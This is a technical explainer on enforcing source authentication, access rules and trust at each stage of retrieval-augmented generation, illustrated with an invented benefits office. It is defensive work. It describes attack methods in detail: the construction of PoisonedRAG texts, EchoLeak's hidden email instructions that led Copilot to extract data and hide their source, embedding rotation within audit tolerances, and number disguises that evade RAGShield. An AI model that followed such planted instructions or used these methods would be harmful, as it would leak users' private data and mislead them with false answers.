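# Policy enforcement at each stage of retrieval-augmented generation: source authentication, access rules and trust-aware ranking

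## How a RAG system works and where rules can be applied

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique in which a language model answers a question using documents that the system fetches from a collection when the question is asked. Without these documents, the model has only its training data, which lacks recent events and an organisation's private files, and it sometimes fills the gap with plausible but false information. Facebook's AI research team introduced RAG in 2020 to reduce these problems, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that nearly every company deployment now uses it.

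Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes a model's answer depend on a collection of documents. The model may repeat false information from the collection or pass on confidential information. Organisations therefore need rules about which documents may enter the collection, which users' questions may draw on them and how the model may use their text. An enforcement point is a place in the pipeline where software checks such a rule and can block, alter or label a document or an answer.

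### From document to answer

Take an invented benefits office whose assistant answers both the public and the office's own caseworkers. Its collection holds four documents:

- A is the current rate notice, digitally signed by the ministry. It sets a housing supplement at £112 a week.
- B is an unsigned post from a public forum, which gives the supplement as £140.
- C is one claimant's personal file. Only her caseworker may open it.
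- D is last year's rate notice, also signed, with last year's rate of £104.

A RAG system does most of its work before anyone asks a question. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into an ingestion phase, which runs whenever a document joins the collection, and a serving phase, which runs for each question. During ingestion, software copies files from shared drives, case systems or websites, then cuts each file into chunks, passages short enough to index and fetch separately. Mu and colleagues explain that a long chunk buries the relevant point among others, while a short one can lose the context that gave it meaning. In notice A, a cut in the wrong place would leave "£112" in one chunk and the date from which it applies in the next.

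An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Passages on similar subjects have embeddings that lie close together. The system stores the embeddings in an index, usually inside a vector database, which can find nearby embeddings quickly. Some indexes use word counts instead, and some use both. The system can also store metadata with each chunk, such as its source, its date and the list of people who may read it. The search works without this metadata, so developers can leave it out.

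When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and gives every chunk a relevance score, a number for how well the chunk matches the question. It keeps the top-k, the k highest-scoring chunks. Many systems add a reranker, another model that compares the question with each of these chunks more closely and reorders them. The system then builds a prompt, from which the language model writes its answer. In the standard template that Hu and colleagues print, the prompt is a numbered list of chunks under the word "Context", followed by the question and nothing else.

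### Why similarity search enforces nothing

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the relevance score of a text T for a question Q as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders that produce the two embeddings (one encoder may do both jobs) and Sim measures how close they are. A common choice is the cosine, (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The score has two inputs, the wording of the question and the wording of the text. The author of the text is not among them, and neither is its date, its signature or the person asking.

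Suppose a member of the public asks the office's assistant how much the housing supplement is per week, and the documents score 0.91 for B, 0.87 for D, 0.86 for A and 0.55 for C (the numbers are invented). With k = 2, the model receives a wrong rate and an expired one, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The forum post, B, matches best because it opened with almost the same question. The two notices, A and D, differ only in a figure and a year, so their order is almost accidental. A larger k would bring in A, but k = 4 would also bring in the claimant's file, C. If the same person asks what income that claimant declared, C ranks first, as it would if her caseworker had asked.

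Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) point out in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* that similarity search finds documents relevant to a query but doesn't check whether the user is allowed to see them. A single search can therefore return documents under different access policies unless something else enforces the rules. Some recent systems do build access rules into the embeddings, but they need a secret transformation for each policy, which ordinary similarity search doesn't have.

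Early releases of several vector databases, which store the embeddings, had no authentication, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. An attacker can reconstruct most of a text from its embedding, so anyone who can read the database can in effect read the documents. Ammann, Ott and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Securing RAG* that embeddings need the same protection as the data they came from. A rule that covers only the assistant's search box would leave document C open to anyone who can copy the index.

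### Wrong answers from poisoned documents

Poisoning means adding or altering documents in the collection so that the system gives answers an attacker wants. Zou and colleagues produced the first such attack on RAG in February 2024. Their attacker could only add a few texts to the collection, for instance by editing Wikipedia, putting up a website that the system collects from, or working inside the organisation. The attacker could not read the collection or query the model.

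A poisoned text must reach the top-k and then lead the model to the false answer. Zou and colleagues wrote a separate part of the text for each purpose. For the misleading part, they asked a language model to write a short passage supporting the false answer (that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, say) and had it rewrite the passage until it worked, which took about two attempts on average. For the retrieval part, they put the target question in front of the passage. No text is more similar to the question than the question itself, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the retriever.

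The test used 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, with five poisoned texts per question. On Natural Questions, a collection of 2,681,468 clean texts, the attack success rate (the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer) was 97% with Google's PaLM 2. It was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO, both larger collections. On Natural Questions, both parts of the poisoned text, the question and the false passage, contributed to this success. The question alone always reached the top-k but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The false passage alone succeeded 69% of the time, because the retriever often failed to select it. On HotpotQA, the false passage alone succeeded every time.

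These results are for 2023 models, in a setting that favoured the attacker. The system retrieved five texts per question, and on Natural Questions 96% of them were the attacker's, so the model had hardly any other evidence to weigh against the false answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more poisoned texts than texts with the correct answer. Hu and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG and similar attacks lose much of their force in realistic systems, where chunking splits up the poisoned texts and users word their questions differently. But they then trained a model to write poisoned texts that survive both, so chunking is not a reliable defence. The 2024 experiment does establish that the size of a collection offers no protection. Five texts among millions were enough, because the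 attacker competes only for the few places in the top-k.

### Disclosure to people without permission

The other harm is that true, private text leaves the collection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines protected knowledge as content that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a policy permits. Its definition of disclosure covers reconstructing the content as well as releasing it. An assistant therefore discloses protected knowledge if it refuses to quote document C but confirms, over several questions, that the claimant earns between £900 and £950 a month.

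Confidential information often leaks without an attacker. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, shows employees only what they already have permission to view. But *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through sites shared with the whole company and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. These files used to be hard to find, and an assistant makes them easy to find. In such cases the software applies the access rules correctly, but the rules are too permissive. The software can also fail to apply a rule. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent and Drafts folders, despite policies meant to prevent it.

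The best-known attack on the same product is EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security made public in June 2025. According to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025), an outsider sent an employee an ordinary-looking email that contained hidden instructions. Copilot, which scanned the mailbox in the background, followed the instructions to search internal files, extract sensitive data and conceal where the instructions had come from. The employee did not have to click on anything. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Aim had found it in January, and Microsoft needed about five months and more than one attempt to fix it. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, so EchoLeak is a researchers' demonstration on a deployed product, not a known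 theft. Another data-theft flaw in Copilot, SearchLeak, followed a year later and required a click, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026).

EchoLeak combined the two harms, because the attacker planted text, as in poisoning, and the result was a disclosure. Checking the employee's permissions would not have prevented this, since Copilot was acting for the employee and could open whatever the employee could. Copilot processed the outsider's email with the same standing as the company's own files. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, attributed the flaw to the way such assistants process trusted and untrusted text together.

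Research on defences often uses the word "protection" for all of these problems. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 118 papers on RAG defences by what their experiments measured. Only 21 mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or could be reconstructed. Others tested resistance to poisoning, or whether an owner could prove afterwards that a system had used a document. A buyer cannot use a good result on one of these measures to judge a defence on the others.

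### Authentic, admitted, permitted, trustworthy, true

The benefits office has to treat authenticity, admission, authorisation, trust and truth as separate questions. A document is authentic if it comes from the source it names and nobody has altered it since; source authentication is the check for this. Admission is the decision whether to let the document into the searchable collection. Authorisation is the decision whether it may be used to answer a particular user, and a document that passes is permitted to that user. A trust score is a number for how much one should rely on a source, a document or a single claim. A claim is true if it fits the facts.

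If the office has admitted all four documents to the collection, the system treats them as follows when a member of the public asks about this year's rate.

| Document | Authentic? | Admitted? | Permitted to this user? | Trustworthy on this year's rate? | True of this year's rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, current notice | Yes, the signature checks out | Yes | Yes | Highly | Yes |
| B, forum post | Unknown, nothing to check | Yes | Yes | Barely | No |
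| C, claimant's file | Yes, from the office's own records | Yes | No, only to her caseworker | Does not bear on it | Does not bear on it |
| D, last year's notice | Yes, the signature checks out | Yes | Yes | No, though highly on last year's | No, though true last year |

No stage of the pipeline can directly check whether a document is true, so trust serves as an estimate. D passes every check of origin and permission and comes from the best available source, yet it gives the wrong answer. A misprint in A would also be signed, admitted, permitted and trusted. B has no signature, but that does not make it a forgery. The post may be exactly what its author wrote, and the author may simply be mistaken. B could even have been right if the ministry had raised the rate last week and a claimant had posted the new figure before the office loaded the new notice.

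### What each stage has to work with

At ingestion the system has the whole file and may have its provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it. Ammann and colleagues describe this step as offline. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so there is time for slow checks. The system can verify the signatures on A and D and decide whether a forum belongs in the collection. Because there is no user or question yet, it cannot decide whether C is permitted, only record who may read it. A document that it wrongly admits is a risk to every later user. Xu and colleagues count 42 attack papers that begin by planting content before retrieval, but only four defence papers that act mainly on the integrity and provenance of the collection.

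Retrieval is the first stage where rules can take both the source and the user into account. The system has the question, the identity of the logged-in user and whatever metadata ingestion attached to the chunks, so it can exclude C from the public's results, either before or after choosing the top-k, and rank A above B. The ministry signed a whole file, but the index holds chunks of it. If ingestion did not copy the source and the period of validity onto each chunk, the retriever cannot tell A from D.

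Prompt building gets less attention than it deserves, as Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Space in a prompt is limited, so evidence can be lost depending on how the system orders the chunks and where it cuts them off. The bare template of numbered chunks also drops their metadata. The model then reads £112 in one chunk and £140 in another. It can detect the conflict, but it has only their wording to judge which one the ministry signed, and an attacker controls the wording of a planted text. Hu and colleagues describe one attack, AuthChain, that adds signs of authority to the poisoned text to make it more credible.

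Software can still inspect an answer after the model has written it, but by then the forbidden text has already influenced the wording. Liu and colleagues tried a filter that stopped a system from repeating runs of eight words from its sources. Copying of longer passages fell to zero, but an attacker who adapted to the system and asked three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For a file like C, the rule therefore has to take effect before the text reaches the prompt.

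## Authenticating a source at ingestion

The best time to authenticate a source is at ingestion, while the system still has the whole file exactly as it arrived. Source authentication is easy to confuse with integrity and authorship. Integrity means only that the bytes are the same as at some earlier time, so an unaltered forgery has perfect integrity. Authorship concerns who wrote the words. The ministry's signature on notice A shows that the ministry issued it, but a contractor may have drafted the text, and what it says may be false.

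### Four ways to check an origin

An allowlist is the weakest way to authenticate a source. It names the web domains and connectors (programs that copy files from a case system or shared drive) from which the system may collect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes allowlists among the defences against attackers who control outside content. An allowlist requires nothing from the publisher, and an encrypted web connection shows which domain sent a file but not who wrote it. If the benefits office allowed Wikipedia, it would also collect any edits by an attacker like the one Zou and colleagues describe. An allowlist also doesn't protect the copy that the office stores.

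A hash manifest protects the stored copy. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, computes a 256-bit string, called a hash, from a file of any size. Changing one digit of notice A gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The office keeps a manifest listing approved files and their hashes, and recomputes a file's hash whenever it loads the file. A match shows that somebody approved this exact file. How strongly it suggests that the file came from the ministry depends on how carefully that person checked. Neither a new notice nor a forged one matches anything on the list, so the office can't use the manifest to distinguish them.

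A digital signature lets the office authenticate a notice it has never seen before. The ministry signs the notice with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to verify the signature. RAND's short guide *Data Provenance* likewise assigns hashes to integrity and signatures to authentication. But the office must first be sure that the public key belongs to the ministry, because an attacker who gets the office to accept his own key as the ministry's will pass every later check. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable transcripts of conversations with language models, assumes that public keys belong to their claimed owners. In practice, an authority that checks identities signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to the ministry.

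A signed provenance record contains a file's history as well as a signature. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its *Content Credentials* also use the term "manifest", but with a different meaning: a set of statements about a file, called assertions, bound into a claim that the signer signs. C2PA (2025) ties keys to signers with X.509 certificates, the kind that websites use. A person then uses the assertions to judge how far to trust the file.

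Publishers mostly attach these manifests to images and video. The C2PA specification added plain text only in version 2.3, dated January 2026. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the documentation of a software library, describes three methods for text in version 2.4. The manifest goes in a script or link element in a web page, in a comment or header block in structured text such as source code, and in a run of invisible Unicode characters in any other text. These characters survive copying and pasting.

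The specification advises using the invisible characters only where no other method is feasible, according to the documentation of a second library, *c2pa_unstructured_text*. The Unicode Consortium's *Embedded metadata in plain text* objects that the method breaks the Unicode Standard's rules for these characters. Ingestion software that strips invisible characters while cleaning text would delete the manifest, so the office would have to verify the manifest before cleaning the text. Publishers can instead keep the manifest in a separate repository, which C2PA recommends for formats that don't support embedding. A C2PA record gives the office more information than a signature alone, but its proof of origin depends on the same kind of signature and certificate.

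### One notice, from the ministry to the prompt

Suppose the ministry issues notice A. It computes the file's hash and signs it together with the source, the version and the time:

h = H(A)

σ = Sign(h ‖ source ‖ version ‖ time)

H is SHA-256, and ‖ joins the items into one string. The signature has to cover the version and the time. If it covered only the hash, an attacker could relabel last year's notice, D, as this year's, and the signature would still verify.

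When the file arrives, the office recomputes h and checks σ with the ministry's public key. It also checks that the key is still valid and that the version is newer than the one it holds. Then it cuts the notice into four chunks, c₁ to c₄. The ministry's signature can't authenticate a single chunk, because nobody can recompute the hash of the whole file from one chunk. The office itself therefore has to bind the chunks to the file.

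It could sign a list of all the chunks' hashes, which would be enough for a short notice. A Merkle tree does the same job for documents of any length with one signature and a short proof for each chunk. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) uses such a tree for recorded speech, and its formula carries over to text with small changes. For each chunk the office computes a hash, called a leaf, from the file's hash, the chunk's position and its text:

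dᵢ = H(h ‖ i ‖ cᵢ)

It then hashes the leaves in pairs and hashes the two results together, which gives the root, R:

n₁₂ = H(d₁ ‖ d₂)

n₃₄ = H(d₃ ‖ d₄)

R = H(n₁₂ ‖ n₃₄)

The office signs R together with h, the source, the version and the settings it used to cut the file.

Suppose c₂ contains the £112. The office stores it with its proof, the hashes d₁ and n₃₄. When the retriever selects c₂, the software recomputes d₂ from the text, combines it with d₁ to get n₁₂, and combines that with n₃₄ to get a root. If the root equals R, the text is unaltered and is the second chunk of notice A. If someone with database access has changed £112 to £140, d₂ changes, the root doesn't match R, and the software drops the chunk. A document of 1,024 chunks needs only ten hashes per proof. The check doesn't require the text of the other chunks, as *A forgery attack on the Block.co blockchain-based digital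 credential certification system* (2026) explains, so it works even if some are confidential.

The ministry signs the file, and the office signs the chunks it cuts from that file. An attacker who controls the office's ingestion software can therefore sign false chunks. An auditor could discover this by cutting the original again with the same settings, if the office has kept the original and the settings. Merkle trees also prove only membership in a set, as *VCT* makes clear. Last year's notice has its own valid root, so a chunk with last year's rate passes the same check.

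### Authentic text with a false embedding

The retriever chooses chunks by their embeddings, and an authentic text can have an embedding that doesn't represent it. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) examines this mismatch on small offline computers, which receive signed packs of texts and precomputed embeddings because computing embeddings on the device is slow. The signature covers both the texts and the embeddings and shows who published them, but it doesn't show that each embedding matches its text. An attacker inside the publisher's system can attach a false embedding to a harmless-looking text so that it ranks first for a question the attacker chooses.

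The device could compute each embedding again and compare. Different processors give slightly different numbers, so the usual check accepts any embedding whose cosine with the recomputed one is at least some threshold τ. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis work out what this tolerance gives away. For a given question, let θ_g be the angle between the question and the right passage, and θ_c the angle between the question and the nearest wrong one. The margin is

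m = θ_c − θ_g

An attacker can rotate the wrong passage's embedding towards the question's by up to arccos τ and still pass the check. The wrong passage ranks first whenever m < arccos τ.

These margins are small. On a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the median margin was 5.2° for one embedding model and 7.4° for another. A threshold of 0.999 allows a turn of 2.6°, which exposes 25% of questions with the first model and 17% with the second. If the attacker doesn't know the question's exact wording, these figures fall to 4.5% and 2.3%. Devices that use low-precision arithmetic to save time need a much looser threshold, about 0.904, which exposes nearly every question. In a test on a Raspberry Pi, a planted note that passed the looser check cut correct answers from 75% to 39%.

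Vector databases have the same weakness when they store compressed embeddings, because an audit has to tolerate the compression error. In a collection of 57,638 documents, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis altered the stored embedding of one document for each of 60 questions. All 60 passed the audit, and the attacker's document ranked first for a quarter of the questions. They propose that the verifier recompute the embedding from the text, compress it, compare the resulting codes with the publisher's and store its own. This caught all 60 altered embeddings and accepted every unaltered one in their samples.

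An office that computes its own embeddings from verified text avoids this problem at ingestion, but it still has to protect the embeddings afterwards. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) proposes VectorPin, a scheme that signs each embedding together with the hash of its source text and the name of the model that produced it. Any later change invalidates the signature. VectorPin does not help if the signer attached the wrong embedding.

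### Keys, versions and deletion

All these checks depend on the private keys. The ministry should keep its key in a hardware device that signs but never releases the key, and the office should do the same with the key that signs its roots. An insider who holds a valid key can get any document through every check.

A bad pack can also have a valid signature. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026), an earlier study by the same team as *Signed but Steerable*, tested a signature and hash check on a series of bad packs. The check rejected a pack from an unknown signer, one with a modified passage and one with the wrong index. It accepted six others: an old pack, a reissue of the current one, an expired one, one built for a different embedding model and two signed with a revoked key. The check took about 4.4 milliseconds, compared with almost 29 minutes to compute embeddings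 for 950 passages, so speed is no reason to leave it out.

Someone could use the same tricks on the benefits office, by sending it last year's notice again or signing a false notice with a key that the ministry cancelled in March. The office therefore needs an up-to-date list of revoked keys, and it must refuse any version of a notice older than the one it has. It can't tell from version numbers that somebody is holding back a newer notice, so each notice should also carry an expiry date. The packs of Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also require signatures from several editors to replace or delete a passage, though one key is enough to add one. With these rules and a public log of updates, the device rejected all 12 structural attacks the researchers tried.

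Revoking a key casts doubt on older documents signed with it. If a thief took the ministry's key in March, the notices that the ministry signed in January are still genuine, but the thief can put a January date on a forgery. A time-stamp from an independent service distinguishes the two, because it proves that a file and its signature existed at a certain time. C2PA provides for such time-stamps. Without them, the office has to find another way to authenticate everything signed with that key.

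If the ministry withdraws notice A, the office has to remove the file, its chunks, its embeddings and anything derived from them. A chunk left in a cache still has a valid proof, because withdrawing a notice doesn't change its root. So at retrieval, the software has to check the root against a list of documents still in force.

### ContextNest

Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, describe a system built around this kind of record-keeping. It is an open specification, with software from the first author's company, PromptOwl, and it decides which documents a retriever may index. Each document is a text file with a header that gives its author, version and status, and only published documents are eligible. By default, authors can publish their own work. In a stricter mode, someone other than the author has to approve it. The hash of each version includes the hash of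 the one before:

chainₙ = H(chainₙ₋₁ ‖ content hashₙ ‖ versionₙ ‖ editorₙ ‖ timeₙ)

If someone changes an old version, or its recorded date or editor, every later hash stops matching. Each publication creates a checkpoint that records the current version of every document. An auditor can use these checkpoints to reconstruct what an assistant could have read on a given day.

Anyone can compute these hashes, since they don't involve a private key. Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge that a person who can write to the store can modify both content and hashes. That person could change a document and recompute every later hash, and the chain would still look intact. To detect this, the office would have to sign the latest hash or keep a copy of it where that person can't reach it.

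The published experiments don't test tampering; that test is still planned. One experiment used 30 questions about facts that had changed between versions. Selecting documents by ContextNest's tags, which led to the right document by design, gave a correct answer for 97%. Keyword search gave 93% when its index included old versions and 90% when it held only current ones. These differences amount to one or two questions, and keyword search did slightly better with old versions included, so outdated text cannot explain most of the gap.

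A second experiment ran 50 questions 20 times each over 1,060 documents. Tags and keyword search returned the same documents every time, while embedding search varied on 40 of the 50 questions. The experimenters caused some of this variation by rebuilding the embedding index in a shuffled order every five runs. The result supports using ContextNest to make retrieval repeatable for an auditor, but it doesn't show whether the documents were authentic.

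### When the text changes form

Hashes and signatures cover exact bytes, but ingestion usually changes those bytes. If notice A is a PDF, a parser must extract its text, and the text has a different hash from the file. A new version of the parser may treat spaces or tables differently, which would invalidate every leaf in the tree. If the office records the parser's version and settings, anyone can run the same parser on the signed file and compare the results.

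A language model's summary or translation is harder to verify because the model may word it differently each time, so nobody can check it by repeating the process. It is in effect a new document whose source is the office, not the ministry. The office can sign a record that a certain model produced it from notice A, and ContextNest has a field for such links, but the record doesn't show whether the summary or translation is faithful.

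Hashes that tolerate small changes are dangerous for text. *MerkleSpeech* uses this approach for audio, replacing exact file hashes with fingerprints based on how a recording sounds. But in text, changing £112 to £121 leaves a passage almost the same by most measures of similarity, and that is the sort of change an attacker would make.

### Poisoned building regulations

Some systems produce derived text for every document they ingest. LightRAG, an open-source system, retrieves from a knowledge graph as well as from chunks. During ingestion, a language model reads each chunk, lists the things mentioned there and the relations between them, and writes a short description of each. LightRAG merges descriptions of the same thing from different documents. The final prompt contains both chunks and descriptions.

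In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) loaded two volumes of official UK building guidance into LightRAG as 850 chunks. Most of the 150 test questions had a definite figure as the answer, such as the width of an escape stair. An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave the attacker's value, left out the true one and was not a refusal. Planting five passages per question succeeded on 33 questions (22%), and planting false relations for the graph succeeded on 22 (15%). These rates are far below PoisonedRAG's 97%, but the prompt had room for 20 chunks, so the planted text appeared alongside the correct evidence instead of replacing it.

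The defence tests used the graph attack, with 72 poisoned questions and 78 others, each asked three times. A filter at retrieval compared each chunk's document with a manifest of official files and their SHA-256 hashes, and ranked unlisted documents so low that their chunks missed the cutoff. In a separate check after generation, a smaller model tested whether the cited evidence supported each sentence of the answer. If the model could not confirm a sentence, the system withheld the answer.

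| Defence | Attack success rate | Refusals on poisoned questions | Correct on poisoned questions | Correct on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Check on answers | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The manifest filter doubled the share of correct answers on poisoned questions. The check on answers stopped attacks mainly by refusing to answer, and it also refused questions that nobody had attacked. A third defence, which compared figures in the graph with a table of official values, made no measurable difference. With all three on, no attack succeeded, but the system answered only 16.7% of the poisoned questions correctly.

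The filter kept planted chunks out of the prompt. In one run with all the defences on, each question had about 55 planted chunks among its candidates, and none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the prompt came from a planted document. A few attacks still succeeded when the filter worked alone, but none of the resulting answers cited a planted chunk. He captured the full prompt three times for each of two such questions. The false claim appeared in the graph's descriptions all six times and never in the chunks. The model that built the graph had copied claims from the planted documents into descriptions, which keep no record of their source, so the filter had nothing to compare with the manifest.

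A genuine document missing from the manifest was treated the same way. The thesis tested this with a real 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 17 correctly when the amendment was in the index but not on the manifest, 16 when it was on both, and 3 when it was on neither. The filter kept out the amendment's chunks, but this does not seem to have reduced accuracy. The amendment's wording still reached the prompt through the descriptions, as the poison had, in 14 of the 16 questions where it was distinctive enough to trace.

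The thesis recommends checking documents before indexing, which would close that route. An unlisted amendment would then be missing from the index, and the number of correct answers would probably be closer to 3 out of 20 than to 17. Genuine amendments therefore need to be recognised quickly, which a manifest alone cannot do. Invented amendments are persuasive. When He planted three false amendment notices in an undefended system, all 18 answers presented the false value as current. A typical answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm and then added that a 2026 amendment had changed it to 900 mm. A publisher's signature would distinguish the real amendment from the invented ones, and the thesis proposes a signed manifest with an authenticated channel for amendments.

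The study covers one system, one model and a small, tidy collection. The filter also checked for unusual chunks, and a variant that did this differently lost 32 percentage points of accuracy on unpoisoned questions. The manifest is therefore the part of the filter with good evidence.

### Sources that sign nothing

Signatures help only if publishers use them, and most web pages, reports and forum posts are unsigned. C2PA's support for plain text is less than a year old. A rule that admits only signed documents would leave many RAG systems with few documents to retrieve.

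An organisation can do part of the publisher's work itself. A member of staff at the benefits office downloads a notice from the ministry's website, confirms that it is the right one and signs a record of the exact bytes received, their web address and the time. The building-regulations study did much the same with files from GOV.UK and a manifest of their hashes. After signing, the office can detect any change to the file or its chunks, but if an attacker had altered the page before the download, the office would sign the altered version without detecting the change.

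Relying on signatures is practical when a few publishers matter most, as in an office that depends on one ministry, but not for thousands of forum posts by strangers. For unsigned documents, a RAND guide lists other checks, including metadata, authorship analysis, forgery detection and content comparison. The guide draws on companies' websites and gives no figures for how well these checks work. An attacker can edit metadata and imitate an official style, so the checks provide clues at best.

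The objection therefore holds for the open web but is much weaker for an organisation's own files and its main official sources. A strict rule would have kept out B, the forum post with the wrong rate, but also any correct unsigned post. The office can instead mark each chunk of B as unauthenticated and keep that mark through to retrieval, so that the software can rank the chunk below a signed notice.

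## Deciding whether an authentic document should be admitted

Suppose a ministry employee changes £112 to £121 in notice A before signing it. The signature is valid, the version is newer than the one the benefits office holds, and the notice has not expired. The notice passes every origin check, and the assistant gives every claimant the wrong rate. A signature shows who sent a document, so the office needs other evidence about the content before admitting the document to the collection.

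### An insider with a valid key

*RAGShield* (Patil, April 2026) states this gap as a formal argument about systems that admit documents on provenance alone. The argument has three premises: the system checks a document's signature but not its content, the insider holds a signing key that the system accepts, and the insider can change a number before signing, so that the signature covers the changed text. The system therefore admits the false document, and the attack succeeds as often as it would with no defence.

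The argument is valid, almost by definition, but it covers only this attacker. An outsider without a key still fails. An organisation can also remove the second premise by requiring someone else to approve each document, as ContextNest does in its stricter mode. An insider acting alone then fails if the approver notices the wrong figure, but to notice it the approver needs something to compare £121 with.

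Embeddings are no help here. Some defences against poisoning look for documents whose embeddings are unusual, and Patil argues that a changed figure barely moves an embedding. Let n be the number of tokens (word fragments) in a document, t the number of tokens in the figure, and B the largest change in any one token's representation. If the embedding η is the average of the token representations, then changing the document from d to d′ moves it by at most

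‖η(d′) − η(d)‖ ≤ (t / n) · B

This bound doesn't include the size of the change in pounds or dollars. The proof assumes that altering the figure leaves every other token's representation unchanged. In modern embedding models, each token's representation depends on the tokens around it, so the proof does not hold as written. Patil's measurements are more convincing. Across 174 altered passages, the average cosine similarity between the original and altered versions was 0.9989 with one model and 0.9979 with another. Changing a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 gave a similarity of 0.9998.

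### Comparing figures with other sources

RAGShield therefore compares the figures themselves. It represents each numerical claim as

c = (e, a, v, u)

where e is the thing described, a is a qualifier, v is the value and u is the unit. Patil's main example is the US standard deduction, an amount that taxpayers can subtract from their income before tax. An insider changes it from $15,000 to $15,500 in a new document, and the software extracts the claim (standard deduction, single filer, 15,500, US dollars).

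The software extracts claims with fixed text patterns, 120 for the things described and 16 for the qualifiers. Tax guidance often leaves the subject out, as in "Enter $12,000 if married filing jointly", so the software takes a missing subject from a nearby sentence. It linked 99.8% of 2,205 figures in real tax guidance to a subject, though not every link was necessarily right. On a hand-labelled set of 25 claims, it found all 25 and added five spurious ones.

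RAGShield stores the claims and their sources in a database called a claim registry. When a new claim arrives, the software looks up the same subject, qualifier and unit, and computes

κ = (other sources that give the same value) / (all other sources for the claim)

A claim is verified if its κ is above 0.8, suspicious if κ is 0, and disputed if κ is anywhere in between. If the registry has only one other source, the claim is suspicious when the two sources disagree and unverified when they agree.

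In the example, three sources give $15,000 and none gives $15,500, so κ = 0/3 = 0. RAGShield blocks the passage and gives the language model one that gives $15,000 instead. If the insider had also altered one of the three sources, κ would be 1/3 and the claim would count as disputed.

A second check uses the official calendar. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), normally announces new figures in October or November, and they apply from January. RAGShield flags a change at any other time of year. In a test with 100 attacks, the registry alone stopped all of them and the calendar alone stopped 22, so the calendar added no measurable benefit. It should help more when an attacker has altered most of the sources.

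Both checks depend on what counts as an independent source. Patil counts two sources as independent if they publish through different channels, such as an agency's own guidance and the government's official journal, even when both repeat one original decision. Comparing such sources can reveal a figure altered in one copy, but not one altered at the origin, because every channel repeats it. If the ministry's leaflets take their rates from notice A, a registry built from the leaflets would confirm £121.

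### 430 altered tax figures

Patil's main test used 2,742 passages from five IRS publications. The registry, built from these same passages, held 199 distinct claims, of which 86 appeared in at least two passages. Patil altered each of the 86 in five ways, by adding $1, $100, $500 or $1,000, or by subtracting about 3% to imitate the previous year's figure. RAGShield detected all 430 attacks, while a check based on embeddings missed 81.6% of them. An attack counted as a success if the altered passage got past the check, so these rates don't measure how often a language model would have given the wrong answer.

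The test left out the 113 claims without a second source. If an insider edits the only passage that contains a figure, there is no other passage to compare it with. The test also counted two sections of the same publication as two sources, but someone who can alter one section of a tax guide can probably alter the other.

Patil also tested an adaptive attacker, who knows that RAGShield relies on text patterns and disguises the figure. Detection fell to 69.1% of 139 attempts. RAGShield caught every use of four disguises but missed every use of three others: writing the number in words, shortening it to "$15.5K", and giving it as a percentage of last year's figure. An attacker who knew this would use only those three, and the registry would detect nothing. Patil argues that language models struggle with the same formats, so the poison loses some of its effect, but the study doesn't measure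 this. A current model has no difficulty with "$15.5K". Extra patterns could handle that format and numbers in words, but detecting the percentage would require arithmetic.

The test of the whole system used only eight questions and TinyLlama, a very small language model. The model gave the altered figure every time without a defence, but answered seven questions correctly with RAGShield. The eighth failed because the software treated $185.00 and $185 as different. Some of the test's labels are also doubtful. One "poisoned" value is $19,000 for the annual gift-tax exclusion, which is the real figure for both 2025 and 2026, according to the IRS (2025). Another is $24,500 for contributions to a 401(k) pension plan, which the IRS announced in November 2025 as the real limit for 2026.

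### A genuine change that looks like an attack

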